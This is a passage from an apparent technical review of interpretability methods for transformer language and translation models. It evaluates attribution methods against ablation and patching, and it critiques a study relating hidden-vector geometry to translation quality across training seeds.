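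The effect also complicates using removal to judge whether contributions are accurate. If layer 20 compensates when layer 18 is removed, the total effect of layer 18 is small, even though layer 18 helped produce the output in the normal run. The contribution describes the normal run, while the ablation also reflects how later layers respond to the removal. A researcher who wants to switch off a behaviour needs the total effect, but a small total effect is not good evidence that the component played no part in the model's original answer.

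### Contributions that are erased or constant

A large projection can also mislead when nothing has been removed from the model. Janiak and colleagues showed this with the first-layer head in GELU-4L whose output six later heads mostly erase. On 30 samples of training text, the head's projections had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the part of the later heads' output that responds to it. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61 per cent of what the first head seemed to contribute, so the first head's projection alone would overstate its net effect.

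The cupboard prompt was one of four written so that the next word would be one the head's output happens to favour. The others included "I went to university at Michigan", which continues with "State", and a sentence in which "Seventh-day Adventist" is followed by "Church". Unrelated input barely changed the head's projection in all four cases, but it greatly changed the projections of four other heads that scored highly on these prompts.

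Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions, but they showed only that its contribution doesn't depend on the prompt. A constant contribution towards "bottom" still enters the sum, even if later heads remove most of it. The evidence also comes from one head in one small model. Still, their practical advice is sound. They recommend averaging projections over prompts with different correct answers and confirming the results by replacing activations and rerunning the model.

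The lookup graph has the same weakness on a larger scale. In GPT-2 small, components of the first layer receive high credit on every prompt. The researchers found this by comparing prompts in which a name occurs twice, such as the one about Alice and Bob, with control prompts in which all the names are different. One fourth-layer head, known to detect repeated names, supplied 4.39 per cent of the credit flowing into the heads that use this information, but only 0.21 per cent on the control prompts. A first-layer head supplied 13.86 per cent on the original prompts and 14.40 per cent on the controls, much as a bias would. Without a good control prompt, one can't tell credit that is specific to the task from credit that is always present, and for some tasks no such prompt exists.

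### Credit that includes indirect effects

LTP and the lookup graph both trace credit backwards through later components, so in principle they can detect a component that contributes nothing directly but that others depend on. Researchers have compared both methods with ablation.

The lookup graph gives each component an interaction score, which measures how strongly its output affects the attention scores or feed-forward inputs of later layers. To test these scores in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers subtracted a component's output from the input to either later attention layers or later feed-forward layers and recorded the rise in perplexity. Among components of the same layer, the rank correlation between the score and the rise in perplexity was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for the feed-forward layers.

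These are strong results, but the researchers chose five components per layer that covered the whole range of scores, which makes a correlation easier to find than among components of similar strength. The interaction scores also come from an earlier step than the credit for a prediction. The results show that the graph measures connections well, but not that a component with a lot of credit is necessary, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* warns against that inference.

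For LTP, the closest comparison is with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt and reruns the model. The researchers scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B both ways on 200 name-completion prompts. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80, and fourteen heads were in the top twenty by both methods. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, was 0.905 among the heads with a real effect under patching, and the signs of those heads' scores always agreed. Across all heads the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise.

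This is better evidence than a masking curve because it compares each head's score with its measured effect. LTP is also much faster than patching, taking 129 seconds on the reading-comprehension data compared with 5,371. But LTP traces only the target token's score, so it misses heads that work by suppressing rival answers.

The researchers also ran a masking test on heads and neurons. They removed the top-ranked components or kept only those, and scored the result in the same way as for words:

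| Ranking | Factual prompts | Name completion |
|---|---|---|
| LTP | 123.50 | 86.87 |
| Attention heads by size of activation | 92.77 | 92.92 |
| AtP (a gradient-based estimate of patching) | 81.39 | 84.39 |
| Length of output | 67.19 | 65.01 |
| Random | 7.78 | 5.69 |

The length of a component's output predicts its importance far better than chance, which gives some support to indicators such as the norm ratio. *DePass* found that, in Llama 2 7B, zeroing the heads and neurons with the highest DePass scores reduced accuracy more sharply than zeroing those with the longest outputs.

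A score above 100 means that the model was more confident in the answer with only the top-ranked components than with all its components, because the ones that lowered its confidence had been removed. Removing them raises the score but does not make the remaining set a more faithful account of the original model.

### Exactness and removal

Here is how the methods did, next to whether their terms add up to the model's output:

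| Method | Adds up exactly | Removing words | Removing components |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | Yes | Passes on four BERT classification tasks | Not tested |
| DePass | Yes | Passes on short factual prompts, fails on film reviews | Passes in its own tests |
| ΔLP | Before the softmax | Not tested by rerunning | Not applicable |
| Vocabulary projection | Yes, with frozen normalisation | Not applicable | Fails in most layers of Chinchilla 7B |
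| LTP | No | Passes, with some exceptions by model | Agrees well with patching for heads that matter |
| Lookup graph | No | Passes on GPT-2 small | Interaction scores pass, credit alone is unreliable |

Having credits that add up exactly is evidently not what makes a method pass, and in one case it did harm. The lookup graph's credits don't add up exactly because it sets a minimum for its denominators. Without this minimum, contributions that nearly cancelled produced enormous credits, and the ranking passed the flipping check on only 53 per cent of prompts, which is about chance. With a minimum of 0.2 or more, it passed on all 15 prompts in that comparison.

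LTP fails to add up for a different reason: it approximates the softmax to pass credit through the attention weights. A variant of LTP instead freezes the attention weights and gates, as most linear decompositions do, and sends all credit through the values. With this variant, the score fell from 38.26 to 27.44 for film reviews and from 87.74 to 30.04 for components on the name-completion task. That task depends on heads that adjust other heads' queries, and these heads get no credit for doing so when the attention weights are frozen.

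## Do the measurements track translation quality?

Removing a word or a component tests a term against a single prediction, but researchers can also test the terms against the quality of a whole model. For example, if a translation model improves by drawing more on the source sentence, the source term should grow longer or align more closely with the hidden vector as the translations get better. To look for such links, Mickus and Vázquez saved translation models at many points in training and compared two indicators, the norm ratio and the cosine, with automatic scores for the translations.

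### Six models that translate into English

Mickus and Vázquez trained six models on different data and tested all of them on Russian:

| Model | Source languages | Training sentences | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, s0 | Russian | 5 million | 1111 |
| Russian, s1 | Russian | 5 million | 1989 |
| Russian, s2 | Russian | 5 million | 20232 |
| Slavic | Russian and other Slavic languages | 33 million | 1111 |
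| Indo-European | The Slavic languages and about 100 more | 58 million | 1111 |
| Multilingual | All of the above and over 200 more | 76 million | 1111 |

The three Russian models were trained on the same data with the same settings and differ only in the random seed, which determines things like the initial weights. Comparing them shows how much a result depends on chance.

The training data come from *The Tatoeba Translation Challenge* (Tiedemann, 2020), which draws on open archives of translated text, including film subtitles, parliamentary proceedings and software documentation. Each of the six models trained for 72 hours on four graphics processors, and Mickus and Vázquez saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. None of the models met the stopping criterion, so they may all still have been improving. Mickus and Vázquez don't report the models' quality scores, so we can't tell how good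 they became or whether they improved at the same speed.

The test set has 19,425 Russian–English sentence pairs. The August 2021 release of the Tatoeba test data has the same number for this language pair, so it is very probably the same set. Helsinki-NLP, the research group that maintains the data, counts 134,296 words in it, or about seven per sentence. Volunteers contributed the sentences, and Tiedemann admits that they make a rather easy test. One of the group's English–Russian models scores 45.5 BLEU on this set and 25.5 to 43.5 on nine sets of news articles. The results may therefore not hold for long or difficult sentences.

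### BLEU, chrF++ and COMET

Mickus and Vázquez scored the translations with three metrics, each of which compares a model's output with a human reference translation. BLEU counts matching sequences of words:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the fraction of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $B$ is a penalty for output that is too short. Suppose the reference is "the dog is black" and the model writes "the dog was black". Three of the four words match, and so does one of the three pairs of adjacent words, but no sequence of three or four words matches. The score is zero because $p_3$ and $p_4$ are zero.

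BLEU normally avoids this problem by pooling counts from all sentences in a test set. Mickus and Vázquez's formula for corpus-level quality instead averages individual sentence scores, and they don't say whether they made an exception for BLEU.

The second metric, chrF++, also looks at sequences of characters. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, defined it using sequences of one to six characters and of one or two words. If $P$ is the average fraction of the output's sequences that occur in the reference, and $R$ the average fraction of the reference's sequences that occur in the output, then

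$$\mathrm{chrF}{+}{+} = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

which gives $R$ twice as much weight as $P$. For the sentence about the dog, ignoring spaces, $P$ is 0.57 and $R$ is 0.61, so the score is 0.60. This is a fairer score than zero for a translation with one wrong verb form.

COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, introduced, is itself a neural network. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes how it works. A multilingual encoder turns the source sentence $s$, the model's translation $h$ and the reference $r$ into vectors, and a small feed-forward network $f_\theta$ predicts a quality score from them:

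$$\hat y = f_\theta\big(\mathrm{enc}(s),\,\mathrm{enc}(h),\,\mathrm{enc}(r)\big)$$

Developers train COMET to predict the scores that people gave to earlier translations. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) notes that BLEU and chrF are fixed rules for matching sequences. Because COMET learns from judgements of individual segments, it is better than BLEU for scoring single sentences.

All such metrics are noisy for individual sentences. For Russian–English translations, Popović found correlations of 0.54 and 0.62 between chrF++ and human scores in two years of an annual competition. A similar score that, like BLEU, uses only sequences of up to four words reached 0.50 and 0.56. The Tatoeba data add some noise because Tiedemann kept every alternative translation as a separate test pair, so the same output can get different scores against different references.

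### Forced decoding and beam search

Mickus and Vázquez first checked whether the indicators depend on how the model produces its translation. In forced decoding, the model predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference translation. In beam search, it generates its own translation by repeatedly extending several partial translations by one token and keeping the most probable results. Because only forced decoding uses the reference, they strongly expected the two methods to produce different geometry, at least early in training.

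At every checkpoint, they averaged each indicator over the whole test set, once for each decoding method. The component split has five terms and the input split has three, and each term has two indicators, which gives 16 measurements per model and 96 in total. For each measurement, they then correlated the two decoding methods' averages across checkpoints.

The agreement was close. Every Spearman (rank) correlation was above 0.986, and every Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the values, was above 0.901. Only seven Pearson correlations were below 0.99, and six of those involved the input term. This term comes directly from the English token the model has just received, so it makes sense that it depends most on whether that token is the reference's or the model's own.

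Mickus and Vázquez conclude that decompositions are invariant to the decoding algorithm, but their test can't establish this because correlations ignore a constant gap or a constant difference in scale between two series. Suppose that a term's average cosine at four checkpoints is 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 under forced decoding, and 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 under beam search. The correlation is perfect, even though the cosines differ by 0.15 at every checkpoint.

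Training affects the values under both methods, which makes high correlations even easier to get. If an indicator rises steadily during training under both methods, the Spearman correlation will be 1 whatever else differs. Averaging over 19,425 sentences also cancels out differences that go in opposite directions in different sentences. Showing that decoding makes no difference would require comparing the two values for the same sentence at the same checkpoint.

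In the test, the average geometry develops in nearly the same way under both methods, so a researcher can use either to follow these averages through training. But this doesn't imply that the model processes a given sentence in the same way when it writes freely as when it follows a reference.

### Changes in geometry and changes in quality

For the second test, Mickus and Vázquez took pairs of checkpoints of the same model. For each pair, they computed the differences in an indicator's average and in the translation score. They report the absolute value of the Spearman correlation between the two sets of differences as a percentage, so 41.3 means a correlation of 0.413 or −0.413.

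For the component split and BLEU, they found:

| Term and indicator | s0 | s1 | s2 | Slavic | Indo-European | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, cosine | 48.5 | 33.6 | 16.8 | 9.9 | 26.0 | 10.8 |
| Cross-attention, cosine | 71.5 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 50.9 | 64.2 | 68.7 |
| Self-attention, cosine | 34.8 | 36.7 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 26.1 |
| Feed-forward, cosine | 46.0 | 56.3 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 72.0 | 68.1 |
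| Biases, cosine | 24.7 | 9.5 | 41.3 | 15.8 | 18.7 | 42.5 |
| Input, norm ratio | 59.5 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 25.7 |
| Cross-attention, norm ratio | 57.0 | 54.5 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 70.0 | 58.1 |
| Self-attention, norm ratio | 74.3 | 80.1 | 75.4 | 65.4 | 75.3 | 45.9 |
| Feed-forward, norm ratio | 57.6 | 31.9 | 56.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 37.9 |
| Biases, norm ratio | 50.4 | 59.1 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.8 |

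The correlations for the input split are mostly lower:

| Term and indicator | s0 | s1 | s2 | Slavic | Indo-European | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, cosine | 26.9 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 9.0 | 23.9 |
| Translation so far, cosine | 3.0 | 16.9 | 36.4 | 25.9 | 48.6 | 49.9 |
| Biases, cosine | 38.7 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 48.8 | 2.2 | 22.5 |
| Source, norm ratio | 29.7 | 15.7 | 43.6 | 24.9 | 66.6 | 26.9 |
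| Translation so far, norm ratio | 63.6 | 46.4 | 53.9 | 26.7 | 68.6 | 35.6 |
| Biases, norm ratio | 63.4 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 31.3 | 61.9 | 43.8 |

Mickus and Vázquez find that many of the correlations are high, so the indicators tend to reflect model quality. But some correlations vary a lot between models that differ only in their random seed. The correlation for the bias term's cosine, for example, ranges from 9.5 to 41.3. They conclude that the relation between geometry and quality is not systematic across models.

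Some of the measurements are more consistent than this suggests. The cosine of the cross-attention term correlates with BLEU at 50 or more in all six models, and at 68 to 72 in the three Russian ones. The norm ratio of the self-attention term is almost as consistent, except in the multilingual model. The seed also generally matters less than the training data. For twelve of the sixteen measurements, the correlations vary less across the three Russian models than across the Slavic, Indo-European and multilingual models. Comparing ranges of three values is crude, but it suggests that the most unstable measurements are not typical.

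The results also vary with the metric. Mickus and Vázquez report that chrF++ and COMET give similar results to BLEU, with some values shifting by about ten points. Between BLEU and COMET, however, 41 of the 96 values change by more than ten points, and one changes by 28. For the bias term's cosine, the correlations with COMET are 3.9, 21.8 and 19.2 in the three Russian models, so s0 falls from second place under BLEU to last. For the norm ratio of the source vector, they are 20.4, 1.3 and 61.6, so a researcher who had trained only one model could have found either almost no link between the source vector's length and translation quality or a strong one.

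### Two accounts of the target side

Each split has a term for the target side, meaning the English translation. In the component split it is the self-attention output, and in the input split it is the vector that the method traces back to the translation so far. Mickus and Vázquez point out that the cosines of these two terms give opposite impressions of s0 and the Indo-European model. With self-attention, the Indo-European model has the lowest correlation of the six models (0.7) and s0 the second highest (34.8). With the translation so far, s0 has the lowest (3.0) and the Indo-European model the second highest (48.6).

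Similarly, on the source side, the correlation with BLEU is between 51 and 72 for the cross-attention term's cosine but at most 33 for the source vector's cosine.

The two splits could both be right despite this disagreement, because the self-attention term also contains information from the Russian sentence. But the terms aren't interchangeable measures of how much the model relies on its own translation, so a finding about one doesn't carry over to the other.

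### Training time as a common cause

A model's translations improve during training, and its hidden vectors change too. The two can therefore correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose that three checkpoints look like this:

| Updates | BLEU | Norm ratio of a term |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 50,000 | 40 | 0.5 |

From the first checkpoint to the second, BLEU rises by 25 and the norm ratio falls by 0.3. From the second to the third, BLEU rises by 10 and the ratio falls by 0.1. From the first to the third, the changes are 35 and 0.4. Larger rises in BLEU always go with larger falls in the norm ratio, so the correlation has a magnitude of 100 per cent. But anything that steadily declines during training would give the same result, even if it did not affect the translations.

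Taking differences doesn't solve this when the checkpoints are far apart. It would help more if the pairs were neighbouring checkpoints, only 1,000 updates apart. Mickus and Vázquez write the pairs as $M_i$ and $M_{i+1}$, which could mean neighbours, but they don't say whether they are or how many pairs they used. Even the differences between neighbouring checkpoints share a trend, because quality and geometry both usually change fastest at the beginning of training. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, could also affect both, since it rises for the first 16,000 updates in these models and then declines.

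One could separate the two explanations by correlating the indicators with quality after adjusting for the number of updates, or by comparing the three Russian models at the same update to see whether the best one has, for example, a longer source term. Mickus and Vázquez had the checkpoints for both analyses but don't report either. They concede in their conclusion that the difference in geometry between good and bad models is mostly trivial. They argue that if every model has its own geometry, any two groups of models will differ, even if geometry is unrelated to quality.

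So the high correlations show that the geometry changes along with quality during training, but not that it explains quality. The low correlations are also informative, because a shared trend tends to raise correlations. The length of the feed-forward term still has almost no correlation with BLEU in the Slavic and Indo-European models, so it is a poor guide to quality there. It could have a more complicated relation to quality, since an indicator that first rises and then falls as BLEU improves can also have a Spearman correlation near zero.

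### What the absolute values hide

Mickus and Vázquez dropped the signs because they wanted to know whether an indicator and a quality score change together, not which geometry is best. This is reasonable when looking at one model at a time, but it causes problems when comparing models.

The three Russian correlations for the bias term's cosine span 32 points if they are 24.7, 9.5 and 41.3. If the second is really −9.5, they span 51 points, and a higher cosine goes with better translations in two of the models and worse ones in the third. The absolute values are the same in both cases. Restoring the signs can increase the distance between two seeds but can't reduce it, so the correlations differ between seeds by at least as much as the published figures do.

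The same problem affects the measurements that look consistent. The cross-attention cosine has almost the same absolute correlation in all three Russian models, but we don't know whether the sign is the same. To use this cosine to judge a new model, we would need to know whether higher values go with better or worse translations.

### The same sentence at two checkpoints

The third test looked at individual sentences, because a link between average geometry and average quality would not help explain why a model translated a particular sentence well or badly. Mickus and Vázquez selected 3,000 sentences and, for each sentence and model, two random checkpoints. They computed the differences in an indicator and in the sentence's COMET score between the two checkpoints, then correlated these differences over the 3,000 sentences. Using the same sentence at both checkpoints removes differences in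 length, difficulty and idiom.

The correlations were much weaker. The table gives the average of the sixteen measurements for each model, with COMET as the metric throughout. The last column comes from a variant of the test with different sentences at the two checkpoints:

| Model | Whole test set | Same sentence | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, s0 | 47 | 13 | 32 |
| Russian, s1 | 45 | 11 | 10 |
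| Russian, s2 | 54 | 10 | 4 |
| Slavic | 30 | 14 | 12 |
| Indo-European | 44 | 17 | 4 |
| Multilingual | 42 | 16 | 20 |

The highest of the 96 correlations for the same sentence is 29.9, for the norm ratio of the bias term in the multilingual model. Squaring it shows that one ranking accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in the other. For a typical correlation of 13, the share is less than 2 per cent.

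Mickus and Vázquez add in a footnote that many of these correlations are spurious, judging by the p-values. This is hard to reconcile with the sample size. With 3,000 sentences, an absolute correlation above about 3.6 per cent is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and 88 of the 96 values exceed that. Most of the correlations are probably real but too weak to be of much use.

They also report that the seeds again vary about as much as the training conditions. One group of results is a clear exception. In the input split, the norm ratios have these correlations with COMET:

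| Term | s0 | s1 | s2 | Slavic | Indo-European | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 13.6 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| Translation so far | 15.7 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 22.6 | 25.8 | 22.5 |
| Biases | 16.9 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 | 23.7 |

The three Russian models are within two points of each other in every row, and all three are below the other models, so the training data matter more than the seed here. The same norm ratios were among the less stable measurements at the corpus level, where their correlations with COMET differed by up to 60 points between seeds. Each sentence-level correlation uses 3,000 differences in COMET, but the corpus-level ones may use far fewer pairs of checkpoints, so chance could explain some of their instability.

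### Why single sentences give weaker correlations

Mickus and Vázquez take the drop from the corpus level to the sentence level as a sign that geometry is better suited to explaining average performance than individual translations. But averaging raises correlations by itself. Suppose that between two checkpoints an indicator and the COMET score both shift by the same amount for every sentence, and that each also has random noise for each sentence, with five times the variance of the shift. Across single sentences, the correlation is

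$$\frac{1}{1+5} \approx 0.17$$

which is close to what Mickus and Vázquez found. If we average over 19,425 sentences, the noise almost disappears and the correlation is practically 1. The relation between geometry and quality is exactly the same in both cases. The lower correlations could therefore come from noise in the COMET scores and in the indicators.

This argument also weakens the evidence from the remaining correlations. In the example, a sentence's geometry is unrelated to its translation quality, and the whole correlation of 0.17 comes from the shift between checkpoints, which all sentences share. Mickus and Vázquez chose the two checkpoints at random, so one is usually further along in training, and the model's general improvement could produce the weak correlations in their table. Subtracting each checkpoint's average from the indicators and the scores before correlating them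 would remove this effect.

Whatever the cause, a user can't rely on an indicator that accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation to judge whether a given sentence was translated well.

### Different sentences at different checkpoints

Mickus and Vázquez acknowledge that using the same sentence twice is debatable. A model trained only on film subtitles will probably translate parliamentary debates badly at every checkpoint, so the test would miss any connection between the model's geometry and its difficulty with such sentences. In an appendix, they therefore repeated the test with two random sentences and two random checkpoints for each comparison.

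Only 37 of the 96 correlations are higher in this version, although the paper reports that they often are, and 22 of those 37 belong to s0 and the multilingual model. In s0, the correlation is 42 for the cosine of the self-attention term, 42 for the cosine of the feed-forward term, and 43 for the norm ratio of the cross-attention term. In s2, which was trained on the same data, the corresponding values are 3, 4 and 1.

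The unusually high correlations for s0 must come mainly from comparisons between different sentences. If they came from a wider spread in quality between checkpoints, because s0 started worse or improved more, its correlations for the same sentence should also have been unusually high, but they were only slightly higher than those of the other two seeds. Perhaps s0's geometry depends more on sentence length, and longer sentences also get lower scores, but Mickus and Vázquez didn't test this. The seed number doesn't explain the difference either, because the Indo-European model used the same one as s0 and has some of the lowest correlations.

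Mickus and Vázquez conclude that the geometry of some models can reflect the quality of individual translations, but that this doesn't generalise to other models trained in the same way. With 3,000 comparisons per model, a difference as large as that between s0 and s2 is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance, so it is stronger evidence of dependence on the seed than the corpus-level results are. But the comparisons still mix differences between sentences with differences between checkpoints. Neither version of the test measures which translations from a single checkpoint are bad, which is what someone using a finished model wants to know.

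## Do models trained alike develop the same geometry?

Mickus and Vázquez's three Russian models share their training data and settings, but the link between geometry and translation quality often differed between them. Mickus and Vázquez then compared the geometry of their six models directly. If training data mattered more than chance, an indicator such as the cosine of the source vector should develop more similarly in two Russian models than in two models trained on different data.

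### Comparing whole training runs

For each model, every term and indicator has a series of values, one test-set average per checkpoint. Comparing two series checkpoint by checkpoint would exaggerate the difference between models that go through the same changes at different speeds. Mickus and Vázquez therefore used dynamic time warping, an algorithm known from speech recognition, where it matches recordings of the same word spoken at different speeds.

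The algorithm matches every value in one series with one or more values in the other, keeping both in order, and finds the matching with the smallest total difference. If $D(i,j)$ is the smallest total for the first $i$ values of series $a$ and the first $j$ values of series $b$, then

$$D(i,j) = |a_i - b_j| + \min\big\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\big\}$$

Suppose that the average cosine of a term develops as follows in three models:

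| Model | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The differences between A and B at each checkpoint add up to 0.4. But B makes the same changes as A, just one checkpoint later, so the warped distance is zero. The distance between A and C is 0.5 with or without warping, because C never reaches 0.6.

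If A and C stayed at 0.6 and 0.4 for another fifty checkpoints, their distance would grow by 10. So if most of the change in a real model happens early in training, the warped distance mainly reflects the value each indicator settles at.

The six models form fifteen pairs. For each term and indicator, Mickus and Vázquez standardised the fifteen distances by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A negative value means that two models are closer than the average pair. Standardising makes it easy to see which models resemble each other but hides how large the differences are. A standardised distance of 2 could correspond to cosines that differ by 0.3 or by 0.003.

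### The p-values

Mickus and Vázquez then used a permutation test to check whether the three Russian pairs are closer than the others. Such a test adds up the distances of the Russian pairs, repeats the sum for other possible selections, and reports the fraction of selections with a total at least as extreme. They obtained these p-values:

| Split | Term | Cosine | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Input | 0.002 | 0.020 |
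| Component | Cross-attention | 0.367 | 0.002 |
| Component | Self-attention | 0.352 | 0.002 |
| Component | Feed-forward | 0.108 | 0.002 |
| Component | Biases | 0.022 | 0.297 |
| Input | Source | 0.503 | 0.222 |
| Input | Translation so far | 0.316 | 0.422 |
| Input | Biases | 0.380 | 0.231 |

None of the six p-values for the input split is below the usual threshold of 0.05, whereas six of the ten for the component split are. Mickus and Vázquez say that if they had used only the input split, they would have rejected much more firmly the idea that decompositions are stable across seeds. With both splits, they conclude that the evidence for explaining models by their geometry is thin, and that the results are brittle, because changing the method can shift the p-value by two orders of magnitude.

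### Shuffling pairs or shuffling models

Judging by the p-values, Mickus and Vázquez must have shuffled pairs of models. There are 455 ways to choose three pairs from fifteen, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/455, or 0.0022, which matches the four values of 0.002 in the table. If they had instead moved the label "Russian" between models, there would have been only twenty possible groups of three, and no p-value could have been below 0.05.

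Shuffling pairs makes the results look more certain than they are, because pairs that share a model are not independent. Suppose that four of the six models, including the three Russian ones, have nearly the same geometry, and that the other two are far from every other model. Four of the 20 ways to choose three models draw only from the close group, so a test that shuffles models gives a p-value of 4/20, or 0.20. The close group contains six of the 15 pairs, and 20 of the 455 ways to choose three pairs draw only from those six. Shuffling pairs therefore gives a p-value of 20/455, or 0.044, which looks significant.

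*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) avoids this mistake in a comparison of small language models with brain activity. The researchers trained ten copies of each model with different seeds and correlated all 45 pairs. They estimated uncertainty by leaving out one whole model at a time, because correlations that share a model are not independent.

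A separate problem is that the p-value of 0.022 for the bias term's cosine is evidence that the Russian models are unusually far apart, while the test was meant to detect whether they are unusually close together. The standardised distances between the Russian models are 0.0, 0.8 and 2.5, which add up to 3.3. Ten of the 455 selections have a total at least that large, and 10/455 is 0.022.

In the other five significant results, the Russian models do form the closest of the twenty possible groups. Shuffling the models would give each of these results a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible. If the sixteen measurements were independent, we would expect about one to reach this minimum by chance, so five would seem like a lot. But all sixteen come from the same six models, so a single coincidence could affect several of them.

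The high p-values are hard to interpret too, because a test with so few models can easily miss a real effect of training data. Mickus and Vázquez also trained only one model on each of the other datasets, so they could not check whether two Slavic models, for example, resemble each other. Three seeds for each of the four datasets would have made twelve models, which can be divided into four groups of three in 15,400 ways, allowing a much more sensitive test.

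### What the distances show

The distances themselves are more informative than the p-values. For the norm ratios of the component split, the average standardised distances between the Russian models and from the Russian models to the others are:

| Term | To each other | To Slavic | To Indo-European | To multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| Cross-attention | −1.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
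| Self-attention | −1.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| Feed-forward | −1.3 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Biases | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For every term except the biases, the Russian models are closest to each other and furthest from the multilingual model, so the lengths of these terms seem to depend on the training data. Less intuitively, the Russian models are closer to the Indo-European model than to the Slavic one, even though Russian makes up a larger share of the Slavic model's data.

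The input split gives a very different picture. These are the distances for the norm ratio of the source vector, with the models rearranged to make the pattern easier to see:

| | s0 | s2 | Slavic | Multilingual | s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2 | −1.0 | | | | |
| Slavic | −1.1 | −1.0 | | | |
| Multilingual | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 | | |
| s1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | |
| Indo-European | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

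The models fall into two groups. Two of the Russian models resemble the Slavic and multilingual models, while s1 resembles the Indo-European model. Every distance within a group is −0.8 or lower, and every distance between the groups is 0.3 or higher. The training data can't explain this grouping. The grouping is stronger evidence that geometry varies from run to run than the p-value of 0.222, which might be high only because there were too few models.

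How much the seeds differ also depends on the indicator. Mickus and Vázquez point out that s1 and s2 often develop very differently. This holds for the cosines, which are further apart for these two models than for the average pair on seven of the eight terms. The norm ratios are further apart than average on only two.

The Russian model s0 has the same seed number as the Slavic, Indo-European and multilingual models, a design flaw that could have made the Russian models look less alike. If a shared seed number gives models similar starting weights, s0 might resemble those three more than it resembles s1 and s2. The distances show no sign of this. Of the three Russian models, s0 has the smallest total distance to the Slavic, Indo-European and multilingual models in only four of the sixteen measurements and ties for the smallest in one more, while chance alone would produce about five.

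### More model-specific than sentence-specific?

Mickus and Vázquez conclude that geometry is often highly model-specific, so findings about one model may not apply to another, even one trained the same way. They therefore doubt whether studies of a few well-known models tell us much about transformers in general.

They also make the stronger claim that geometry reflects the characteristics of the particular model more than the computations for a particular sentence. None of their tests compares these two influences. The warping test averages each indicator over all the sentences before comparing models, so it can't show how much the indicators vary between sentences. The sentence-level test measures how well the indicators track translation quality, but an indicator could vary greatly between sentences without tracking quality.

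One could test the claim by splitting each value of an indicator into an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the sentence, and a remainder. If the model effects varied more than the sentence effects, the claim would be right for that indicator. Mickus and Vázquez computed indicators for individual sentences in all six models, so they had the data for this test, but they don't report running it.

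### Splitting vectors by position and context

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, apply the same arithmetic to hidden vectors. They give a model many texts of equal length and split the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ into four terms:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors at a given layer. The position term $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and the context term $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The last term is the remainder.

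In an example with two texts of two tokens each, one entry of the token vectors is 6 and 10 in the first text and 2 and 2 in the second. The overall average is 5, the position terms are −1 and 1, and the context terms are 3 and −3. For the first token of the first text, these add up to $5 - 1 + 3 = 7$, so the remainder is $6 - 7 = -1$.

This decomposition is also exact. Unlike the component and input splits, it uses only the finished hidden vectors, so it needs no frozen quantities and no rule for activation functions. But its terms depend on the sample of texts, and it doesn't trace anything to a sublayer or an input word.

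Song and Zhong applied it to several pretrained models and found much the same structure in each. The position terms lie close to a space of about ten dimensions and form a smooth curve, often a spiral. The context terms cluster by topic. The table gives averages over layers. The second column measures how large the position terms are relative to the hidden vectors, after subtracting $\mu$ from the latter. The last column is the average overlap in direction between position and context terms, where 0 means that they are at right angles:

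| Model and texts | Relative size of position terms | Estimated dimensions | Overlap with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web pages | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.05 |
| BERT, web pages | 0.78 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM, web pages | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2, web pages | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 0.07 | 8.7 | 0.32 |

The number of dimensions hardly changes between models, but the relative size of the position terms varies from 0.84 to 0.07. Much of this difference probably comes from the architecture. GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each input embedding, whereas BLOOM and Llama 2 use position only when computing attention scores. Song and Zhong describe position and context as nearly orthogonal, but the overlap between them in BLOOM and Llama 2 is greater than the figure of about 0.1 that they give for random vectors.

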